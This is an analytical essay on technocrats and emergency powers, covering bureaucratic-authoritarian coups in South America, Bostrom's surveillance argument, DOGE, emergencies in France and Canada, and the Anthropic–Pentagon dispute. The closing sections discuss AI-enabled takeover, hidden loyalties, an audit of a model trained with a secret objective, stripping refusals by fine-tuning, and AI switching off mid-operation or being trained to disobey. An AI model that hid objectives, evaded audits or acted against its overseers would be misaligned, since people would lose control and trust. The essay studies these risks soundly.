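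O'Donnell wrote in *Reflections on the Patterns of Change in the Bureaucratic-Authoritarian State* that bureaucratic-authoritarian governments pretended to reduce political issues to "technical" problems. For example, a finance ministry can present the political question of how high to set the minimum wage as a calculation about inflation.

He thought the most important difference between the regimes was the level of threat before the coup, meaning how strongly the upper classes and their foreign allies believed that popular leaders were about to end capitalism. A greater threat should lead to harsher repression. It should also give the regime more time, because middle-class people who regret supporting the coup will be too afraid of the workers' leaders to join forces with them.

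On this theory, political violence matters mainly because it adds to fears about property. A wave of strikes under a Marxist government could therefore do more to cause a coup than a guerrilla campaign would.

### Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina

Brazil had no serious guerrilla war in 1964. President João Goulart wanted land reform, and a sailors' mutiny in March convinced many officers that he was encouraging indiscipline in the ranks. The army overthrew him within days. General Humberto Castelo Branco became president, and the economist Roberto Campos ran economic planning.

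The new rulers purged Congress but kept it open, and the old political parties survived until October 1965. In December 1968 the lower house refused to let the government prosecute a deputy for a speech against the army. The next day the government issued Institutional Act No. 5, which let the president close Congress and suspended habeas corpus for political crimes. Remmer and Merkx, in *Bureaucratic-Authoritarianism Revisited* (1982), observe that mass arrests and widespread torture began only after this. They attribute the harsher repression to hard-line officers and to the student, church, labour and guerrilla opposition that had grown since 1967. In Brazil, then, most of the guerrilla violence came after the seizure of power.

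Uruguay had a serious guerrilla movement, the Tupamaros, who kidnapped and killed officials. In April 1972 parliament declared a "state of internal war", and within months the army had largely beaten the guerrillas. President Juan María Bordaberry nevertheless dissolved parliament on 27 June 1973, with the army's support. The left was also in no position to take power legally, having done poorly in the 1971 election.

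The army may have mattered more than the threat by then. It had gained power during the campaign, and in February 1973 it forced Bordaberry to accept a security council that gave officers a say in policy. Svolik describes a similar problem, in which soldiers who protect a government can demand a share of its power. In 1976 the officers removed Bordaberry too.

Repression in Uruguay was far out of proportion to the remaining guerrilla threat. Amnesty International estimated in 1976 that the country had 6,000 political prisoners, or one for every 500 people. Remmer and Merkx suggested that repression there may have exceeded Chile's, although far more people died in Chile. O'Donnell, in *Reply to Remmer and Merkx*, doubted that anyone could rank the countries on such incomplete information.

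Argentina in 1976 fits the theory better. Left-wing guerrillas and right-wing death squads were killing people every week, inflation was out of control, and unions were challenging managers in the factories. But President Isabel Perón's government had already ordered the army to "annihilate" subversion in 1975, so the army did not need a coup to fight the guerrillas. The army took power on 24 March 1976 and put José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz, a businessman, in charge of the economy.

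An official commission later documented nearly 9,000 disappearances carried out by the security forces, and human rights groups estimate up to 30,000. Unions remained active despite this repression. Remmer and Merkx cite reports of more than 1,300 labour disputes in Buenos Aires province in two months of 1978.

### Did the experts deliver?

Rulers who justify their power by claiming competence invite people to check their results. The figures below, from Remmer and Merkx, are averages for the four years after each coup, except for Argentina's 1976 coup, where they cover three years.

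| Coup | Threat, according to O'Donnell | Growth a year | Inflation a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1966 | Low | 5.0 percent | 16.7 percent |
| Brazil, 1964 | Intermediate | 5.5 percent | 39.9 percent |
| Uruguay, 1973 | High | 3.4 percent | 66.9 percent |
| Argentina, 1976 | High | 2.6 percent | 170.4 percent |
| Chile, 1973 | High | 1.4 percent | 296.0 percent |

Growth was lower and inflation higher in the three cases where O'Donnell thought the threat had been greatest. But those coups all took place in the 1970s, when the world economy was in worse shape, so the threat may not explain the difference.

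Good economic results did not keep a regime in power. Argentina's economy grew at close to Brazil's rate after 1966, yet its regime collapsed in 1973 while Brazil's lasted until 1985. Both regimes faced rivalry between officers. O'Donnell recalled that Argentina's General Juan Carlos Onganía was constantly at risk of a coup until one removed him in 1970, and that Brazil's officers settled some presidential successions through thinly disguised putsches.

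### The critics

O'Donnell had argued that these regimes arose partly to "deepen" industry, which meant making machinery and materials as well as consumer goods. The economist José Serra found little support for this in Brazil, where the theory should have been strongest. Another economist, Albert Hirschman, thought all the existing economic explanations were inadequate and that political ideas deserved more attention. The SSRC essay points out that Colombia and Venezuela were also fairly industrialised but avoided this kind of regime. It adds that intervention by the United States and fear of another Cuban revolution may have been necessary causes.

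Remmer and Merkx argued that no case could prove O'Donnell wrong, because his later definition of a bureaucratic-authoritarian state included some of the effects he wanted to explain, such as the exclusion of workers from economic gains. A regime without these effects would not count as an example.

O'Donnell conceded that "threat" was a blunt concept and said he had never considered it the only cause. He still thought it distinguished the milder coups of the 1960s from the harsher ones of the 1970s, and the figures on repression mostly support him. His theory seems most useful for explaining why officers and economists wanted the same thing. It is less useful for predicting coups, because it rests on five regimes in four neighbouring countries whose officers watched and learned from one another.

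### An argument that experts could make in good faith

South America's economists said that only they could deal with inflation. A future group might say the same about a much worse danger, and it might be sincere. The philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), provides most of the argument such a group would need:

1. *Some future invention may make mass destruction easy.* Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physics happened to make bombs difficult to build, but the next discovery might not be so forgiving.
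2. *Somebody would use it.* A few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If they are one in a million, which Bostrom thinks is plausibly too low, there are about 8,000 of them.
3. *Milder defences would fail.* Scientists can rediscover a secret, the materials may be everywhere, and punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die.
4. *Only surveillance of everyone would be enough.* Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1 percent of the world's income.
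5. *The system must exist before the invention does.* It would take years to build, and the warning might be only hours or days.

Bostrom concludes that this is a reason to develop such capacities, though other considerations might outweigh it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether surveillance would be worth it overall. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control everyone's lives. Even a system that nobody had switched on would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a bad government could later start using it.

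People planning a seizure of power would have to add a sixth premise that Bostrom does not argue for: elected governments will not act in time, so those who understand the danger should act without permission.

The sixth premise is the weakest, partly because of the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom discusses in a note. Suppose 20 groups of experts could each attempt a takeover, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it must. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The group that acts is likely to be the most alarmed, but it may not be the best informed.

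Errors are also a serious problem for the fourth premise, because would-be destroyers would be even rarer than ordinary attackers. With the error rates of the loose setting described earlier, a worldwide system would miss 800 of the 8,000 plotters and flag some 11,000 harmless people for each one it caught. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of several cities the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. This system would flag about a hundred times that many. The error rates might be far lower, though, if the system relied on footage of someone assembling a bomb, which is much better evidence than a software prediction of intentions.

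Abuse could even increase the danger. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation is not fixed, because totalitarian rule creates more of them. His main illustration comes from a novel, in which a scientist turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father, so the claim is more of a hypothesis than a finding. He would rather map possible technologies in advance and keep people away from the dangerous ones, which may be hard for inventions nobody has thought of yet.

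Bostrom proposes dividing control to reduce the risk of abuse. Several independent bodies would have to approve each use, and officials would see only what they needed. He admits it is uncertain whether this could work in practice. A group that had just seized power would also have little reason to accept such limits.

An elected government can reverse most bad policies, but it may be impossible to overthrow rulers who can see every conspiracy. Suppose surveillance would cut the chance of a civilisation-destroying invention from 10 percent to 5 percent. If it also raised the chance of permanent tyranny by more than five percentage points, and tyranny were equally bad, building the system would be a mistake. Bostrom replies that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis. This supports open debate now, but gives little support to a sudden takeover after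 an attack.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, called Bostrom's plan a one-size-fits-all antidote. One commenter objected that Bostrom discusses the downsides. That is correct, but people who want more power may borrow his argument and leave out the reservations.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

A technical group might try to take power through a government's existing computer systems. Critics accused the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) of doing this in the United States. President Trump created it by executive order on 20 January 2025, with the businessman Elon Musk as its public face. Trump told agencies to give DOGE teams full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems.

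Control of these systems can give someone real power. A single Treasury bureau makes almost nine in ten federal payments, worth more than $5 trillion a year. Someone who could secretly change its software might cut off a state or a charity without the cooperation of thousands of clerks. The Treasury's most senior career official left on 31 January after a dispute over DOGE's access.

In February the researcher Eryk Salvaggio called these events an "AI coup" in Tech Policy Press. He argued that replacing officials with AI would give political decisions to the engineers who ran it and make those decisions look technical. O'Donnell had made much the same argument about Argentina's economists.

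Trump's supporters saw a lawful, if aggressive, reform. He had promised an efficiency commission under Musk before the election, and presidents are supposed to direct the executive branch. Waste was also a problem, since government auditors had estimated about $162 billion in improper payments in 2024.

The courts did not fully support either side:

- In March 2025 a judge found that Musk had probably exercised powers he did not legally have when DOGE helped to dismantle the foreign aid agency, USAID. An appeals court put the ruling on hold ten days later.
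- In June another judge found that the government's personnel office had broken privacy law and its own security practices by giving DOGE access to its records.
- The same month, the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In August an appeals court lifted limits on their access at three other agencies.

Internal reviews found rule violations but no secret takeover. The Treasury had mistakenly and briefly given a 25-year-old DOGE employee the ability to change one payment system. Its review found no sign that he had altered anything, though he had emailed unencrypted personal data. The case at the Social Security Administration was more worrying. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff there had shared data through an unapproved outside server. One of them had also signed an agreement with a group that hoped to overturn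 election results in some states, though the agency had not established that the group received any data.

AI played a modest part. ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only the opening pages of many contracts and greatly overestimated the value of some. Staff then reviewed its suggestions.

Although some of DOGE's actions were probably illegal, calling them an "AI coup" exaggerates what happened, because DOGE got its power from Trump. When security officials at USAID refused to let DOGE staff see restricted material, the administration put those officials on leave. When the US Institute of Peace locked DOGE out of its building in March 2025, DOGE got in with the help of the Washington police. DOGE's actions were not an emergency seizure of power either, since no attack had preceded them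 and Trump had not declared an emergency to create DOGE.

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and quarrelled publicly with Trump within days. Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies, and Musk does not seem to have kept any control over federal systems. In November the head of the personnel office said DOGE no longer existed as a central body, though some of its former staff still had government jobs.

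### Experts without a patron

There seems to be no clear case of technical experts taking over a national government without the support of an army, an elected leader or a mass movement. António de Oliveira Salazar of Portugal probably rose furthest. Officers who had seized power in 1926 could not manage the budget, so in 1928 they made him, an economics professor, finance minister. He demanded control over every ministry's spending, became prime minister in 1932 and ruled until 1968. But the army had put him in office, and his rule continued to depend on it.

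Iran's clerics are a harder case, because their doctrine gives the highest authority to an expert in Islamic law. But they came to power in 1979 through a mass movement, and within months they created their own armed force, the Revolutionary Guards.

Technical experts cannot seize power just by being indispensable. In August 1981 about 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike, and few groups of workers were harder to replace. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers kept many of the planes flying. The controllers wanted better pay and conditions, not political power, but engineers who threatened to shut down a payment system would face the same problem. The harm they could cause would not make soldiers or judges obey them.

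If technical experts tried to seize power against the wishes of a patron such as a president, the patron could currently revoke their passwords, send police to the data centre or cut off its electricity. To succeed, the experts, including the AI company executives Forethought worries about, would need advanced AI systems that could withstand all of this. They would also need machines that could use force on their behalf, or a way to stop existing armies from using it, and enough automated labour to keep the country running if people refused to work. No AI system is publicly known to provide these capabilities.

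AI could also weaken the experts' position. A government with capable AI of its own could replace rebellious engineers more easily than Reagan replaced the striking air traffic controllers.

Even if the experts succeeded, they would still have to decide who controlled the AI. South America's generals had to bargain with one another because each commanded troops. In a technical group, whoever gained final control over the AI could dismiss the others and rule as a strongman.

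## What ends an emergency, and what limits the use of AI in one

Generals or engineers who had seized power would have an obvious reason to keep their surveillance systems, but elected governments with no plans to seize power often keep theirs too. France still has versions of powers it adopted after terrorist attacks in 2015. Canada, however, gave up its 2022 emergency powers after nine days.

### Why temporary powers stay

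Fear of blame is probably the main reason leaders keep emergencies in place. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an attack next year. If she ends the emergency and an attack follows, she loses 100 points of reputation. If she keeps it, she loses 10 points to critics, but nobody blames her for an attack. Her expected loss is 20 points if she ends the emergency and 10 if she keeps it. She therefore keeps it, even if the powers do nothing to prevent attacks.

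On the afternoon of 14 July 2016, President François Hollande of France said the state of emergency would end within two weeks. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and Hollande announced an extension. The state of emergency had been in force during the attack and had not prevented it, but very few members of parliament accepted this as a reason to let it end.

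Agencies also get used to new powers. Police who can search a home on an official's order have little desire to go back to asking a judge, and after a year or two they will have trained their staff to use the quicker method.

Officials can still hold data after the rules for its use change. Singapore's government said in 2020 that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace COVID-19 contacts. In January 2021 it confirmed that police could use the data in criminal investigations. After an outcry, parliament limited police use to serious crimes, and the government deleted nearly all the data when the programme ended. Deleting records, however, does not change an AI model already trained on them.

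### France since 2015

Jihadists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law, which let officials order house searches and house arrests without a judge's approval. Police carried out more than 4,000 such searches over the next two years.

Most of the emergency's benefit seems to have come early. In January 2016 Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led parliament's monitoring of it, said it had already achieved most of what it could. Two weeks later he became justice minister in a government that soon extended the emergency again.

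Some of the measures had little to do with terrorism. The authorities put 24 climate activists under house arrest before the Paris climate summit, and Amnesty International counted 155 bans on demonstrations in the first 18 months. The government argued that police guarding a march could not also guard against terrorists.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, under President Emmanuel Macron, but only after a new security law had put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could restrict a suspect to one town, close places of worship and set up security zones. House searches now needed a judge's approval, which was a real improvement. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and made them permanent in 2021. The 2017 law probably made it easier for ministers to end the emergency without seeming to weaken security.

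Algorithmic video surveillance came later, without an emergency, when a law of May 2023 allowed it as an experiment for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software detects situations officials defined in advance, such as an abandoned object or a sudden crowd movement, and alerts a human operator. The law bans face recognition and automatic links to other databases. According to a text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that repeats these rules, an alert cannot by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person.

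The experiment was supposed to end in March 2025. The government tried to extend it through a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council found the extension unrelated to the bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, noted in a legal filing. The Council did not object to the cameras. Parliament later extended the experiment to the end of 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics.

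In 2026 it moved the date to the end of 2030. According to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, Senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie complained that the software did not work on crowd movements or weapons and gave uneven results on abandoned objects. Interior minister Laurent Nuñez called the software indispensable for operators who have to watch many screens.

The new law, which took effect in August, also extends the technology from events to buildings and public places that face a serious threat. Each authorisation lasts up to three months, but officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) warns that renewals could make an authorisation almost permanent. The group campaigns against the technology, but its reading of the rule seems right.

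In October the interior ministry had apparently not yet published the list of eligible sites. The law still does not allow the software at protest marches. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale* (2026) found no sign that police used it during the cost-of-living protests of 17 October, which led to more than 2,000 arrests. Several local authorities did let police film from drones that day.

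In France, the limits on what the software may do have held so far, but the limits on when and where police may use it have not. An alert about an abandoned bag would be of little use to someone trying to seize power, but the same law's rules on number plates could be more useful. La Quadrature du Net says these rules let the authorities keep records of vehicles' movements for a year and consult them outside a criminal investigation, and let intelligence agencies analyse the records with algorithms.

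Boursorama's *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol* reports that Paul Midy, a member of parliament who wants to legalise similar software in shops, said 2,000 to 3,000 shops already used it without authorisation. Parliament dropped his proposal from the 2026 law.

### Canada in 2022

For about three weeks in early 2022, protesters against COVID-19 rules filled the centre of Ottawa with trucks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since the law passed in 1988. The government banned some gatherings and told banks to freeze the assets of people involved. Banks froze about 280 accounts, holding roughly 8 million Canadian dollars, without a court order.

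Police cleared the streets within a week, and the government revoked the emergency on 23 February. Canada's law made an emergency harder to prolong than France's did. Both houses of parliament had to vote on the declaration, which would have lapsed after 30 days, and the government had to hold a public inquiry afterwards. Trudeau also led a minority government. The House of Commons approved the declaration by 185 votes to 151, with another party's support, and the Senate was still debating it when he revoked the emergency.

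But Canada also had an easier decision, because everyone could see when the trucks had left, while nobody can be sure that a terrorist threat is over. The fact that Canada ended its emergency quickly is therefore only modest evidence that its law works better.

The inquiry and the courts disagreed on whether the government had met the legal test for an emergency. In February 2023 the judge who led the inquiry, Paul Rouleau, found with some reluctance that it had. He also criticised the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen. The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the government had not met the test. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed in January 2026, finding no reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed, as CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) reports. The government still maintains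 that its measures were targeted, proportionate and temporary.

The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa’s Emergencies Act appeal*. The lower courts' rulings stand for now. They may make a future government more careful, but they came too late to help anyone whose account the banks had frozen. In April 2022 the government made one emergency measure permanent, the extension of its money-laundering rules to crowdfunding websites, which the protesters had used to raise money.

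### Which legal limits work

Britain passed a "temporary" anti-terrorism law in 1974, eight days after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The law would expire automatically unless Parliament renewed it, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over a quarter of a century later. The Labour opposition voted against renewal for much of that time, but a governing majority can renew a law without the opposition's support.

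Expiry dates work better when new information comes out before the deadline. In 2006 the US Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 temporary surveillance provisions permanent. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The relevant part of the law was due to expire in June 2015, so Congress had to act, and it ended the bulk programme.

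Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes that the executive should act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority in the legislature could then approve two months of emergency powers. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

| Vote in the National Assembly | For | Against | Share in favour | Ackerman's threshold at that point |
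|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 551 | 6 | 99 percent | Simple majority |
| February 2016 | 212 | 31 | 87 percent | 60 percent |
| May 2016 | 46 | 20 | 70 percent | 80 percent |
| July 2016 | 489 | 26 | 95 percent | 80 percent |
| December 2016 | 288 | 32 | 90 percent | 80 percent |
| July 2017 | 137 | 13 | 91 percent | 80 percent |

Only the May 2016 vote would have failed, and more supporters might have turned up if the result had been in doubt. A failure would have ended the emergency while the authorities were using emergency powers to restrict protests against a new labour law. But parliament would almost certainly have approved a new emergency after the attack in Nice that July.

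Requiring larger and larger majorities to extend an emergency would do more to limit a leader whose party has a majority but faces strong opposition. Viktor Orbán's two-thirds majority in Hungary could have sustained an emergency for about four months under such a rule, but it was also large enough to change the constitution and remove the rule. President Bukele's allies in El Salvador hold 57 of 60 seats, enough to meet every threshold.

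South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a 60 percent majority for each extension after the first. The country has hardly tested it. During the pandemic the government, whose party held 57.5 percent of the seats, instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law. A minister could extend this every month without a vote in parliament, and it lasted two years. The disaster law may have suited a pandemic better, but the case shows how easily a government can avoid a strict emergency clause when a looser law is available. Similarly, in France in 2017, an ordinary majority made emergency powers permanent.

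*Legislative veto.* South Korea's parliament could end martial law in 2024 by a simple majority. The US Congress had a similar power, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling the president has been able to veto such a decision. When Congress voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. In March 2025, to avoid a vote on the emergency behind some of Trump's tariffs, the House majority declared that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days, so the deadline for a vote could not arrive.

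Court review can be quick, as it sometimes was for National Guard deployments in the United States in 2025, but it took almost two years in Canada. It is unlikely to restrain a legislative majority that can replace the judges, as El Salvador's did.

All four designs depend on someone outside the leader's control who can say no. This fits Peltz's findings on independent courts and opposition parties, though nobody seems to have measured each design's effect separately.

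### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some of the most important limits on government use of AI are in contracts rather than laws. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

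Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label it a risk to national security, or perhaps use a law meant for essential companies to force it to cooperate. These details come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

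Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The company sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.
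- In Washington, DC, an appeals court upheld the designation under the second law by 2–1 on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing. In the meantime, the department can keep excluding Claude from its systems and defence contracts.

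The rulings also describe Anthropic's control differently. Lin found that its limits were purely contractual, and that it could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. The appeals court's majority said that Anthropic could enforce them by training the model. Both can be true, since a company may be unable to monitor or change a system already running on military computers but able to train the next version to refuse prohibited requests.

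The case for letting companies refuse some uses of their AI is strongest in an emergency. A promise to allow all lawful uses sets no limit beyond the law, which may change within days of an attack. If a president claimed new powers to monitor Americans, a supplier that had made this promise would have no contractual grounds to object, but one whose contract banned such monitoring would.

However, voters did not elect Amodei, and they cannot remove a company's executives the way they can remove a president who misuses AI. A company that can refuse to help with mass surveillance might also refuse to help with a legitimate war, or with defending an elected government against a coup. The appeals court's majority worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

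This objection seems weak when a company states its limits before signing, because the government can buy from someone else. It would be much stronger if a company switched off a system during an operation or secretly trained it to disobey. The punishment may also lead other companies to decide that refusing is too expensive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

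### Several suppliers, and records of use

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI from several companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's system would not affect the whole army. But more suppliers make it easier to get around a refusal. If each company independently had a 70 percent chance of refusing an abusive request, a government with one supplier would have a 30 percent chance of getting what it asked for. With five suppliers, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Using several suppliers therefore protects better against abuse by a company than against abuse by the government. A law that bound all the suppliers would avoid this problem.

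Laws that limit AI surveillance tend to have exceptions for emergencies. The European Union's AI Act restricts live face recognition by police in public places, but lets member states permit it against an imminent terrorist threat. In urgent cases, police can start using it before they have approval, as long as they request approval within 24 hours. The act does not cover national security.

Rules are also hard to enforce without records of what officials did. The version of Claude for national security agencies gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, so it had no direct way to tell whether the department was respecting Anthropic's limits. Logs would be more useful if a court or a parliamentary committee held copies that the executive could not delete. It is crucial who reads the logs, since in Xinjiang the police platform's records helped the government control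 its own officials.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their users order them to. They warned of "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to their users but willing to break the law for them. They thought such refusals especially important in government, where obedient AI agents might replace people who can refuse orders.

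This would probably work best against a leader who breaks a clear rule, as Fujimori did in Peru. It would do much less against emergencies that are formally lawful, such as Turkey's after 2016. Canada's 2022 emergency is a hard case, even though the government was not trying to seize power. A law-following AI system at a bank would almost certainly have frozen the protesters' accounts, because no court found the emergency unlawful until two years later.

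Forethought's other proposals could fill part of this gap. It wants AI companies to forbid their systems from helping with coups, test them for hidden loyalties, and be open about what they can do. It also wants several institutions to have access to the most capable systems. A specific ban, such as never helping to stop a parliament from meeting, is easier to apply under pressure than a general duty to obey the law. But if companies alone decide what to ban, the objection about unelected executives applies again.

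No one has tested these safeguards against a real attempt to seize power, but there is some evidence on whether auditors can find an AI model's hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data. Outside inspectors of a military system would therefore need much more access than armies usually allow.

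Safeguards inside a model can also be removed. Researchers have removed refusals from several models with a small amount of extra training, so a ruler with his own copy of a model could try the same. He would need engineers willing to do it, and they might stall, as some of Yoon's officers did.
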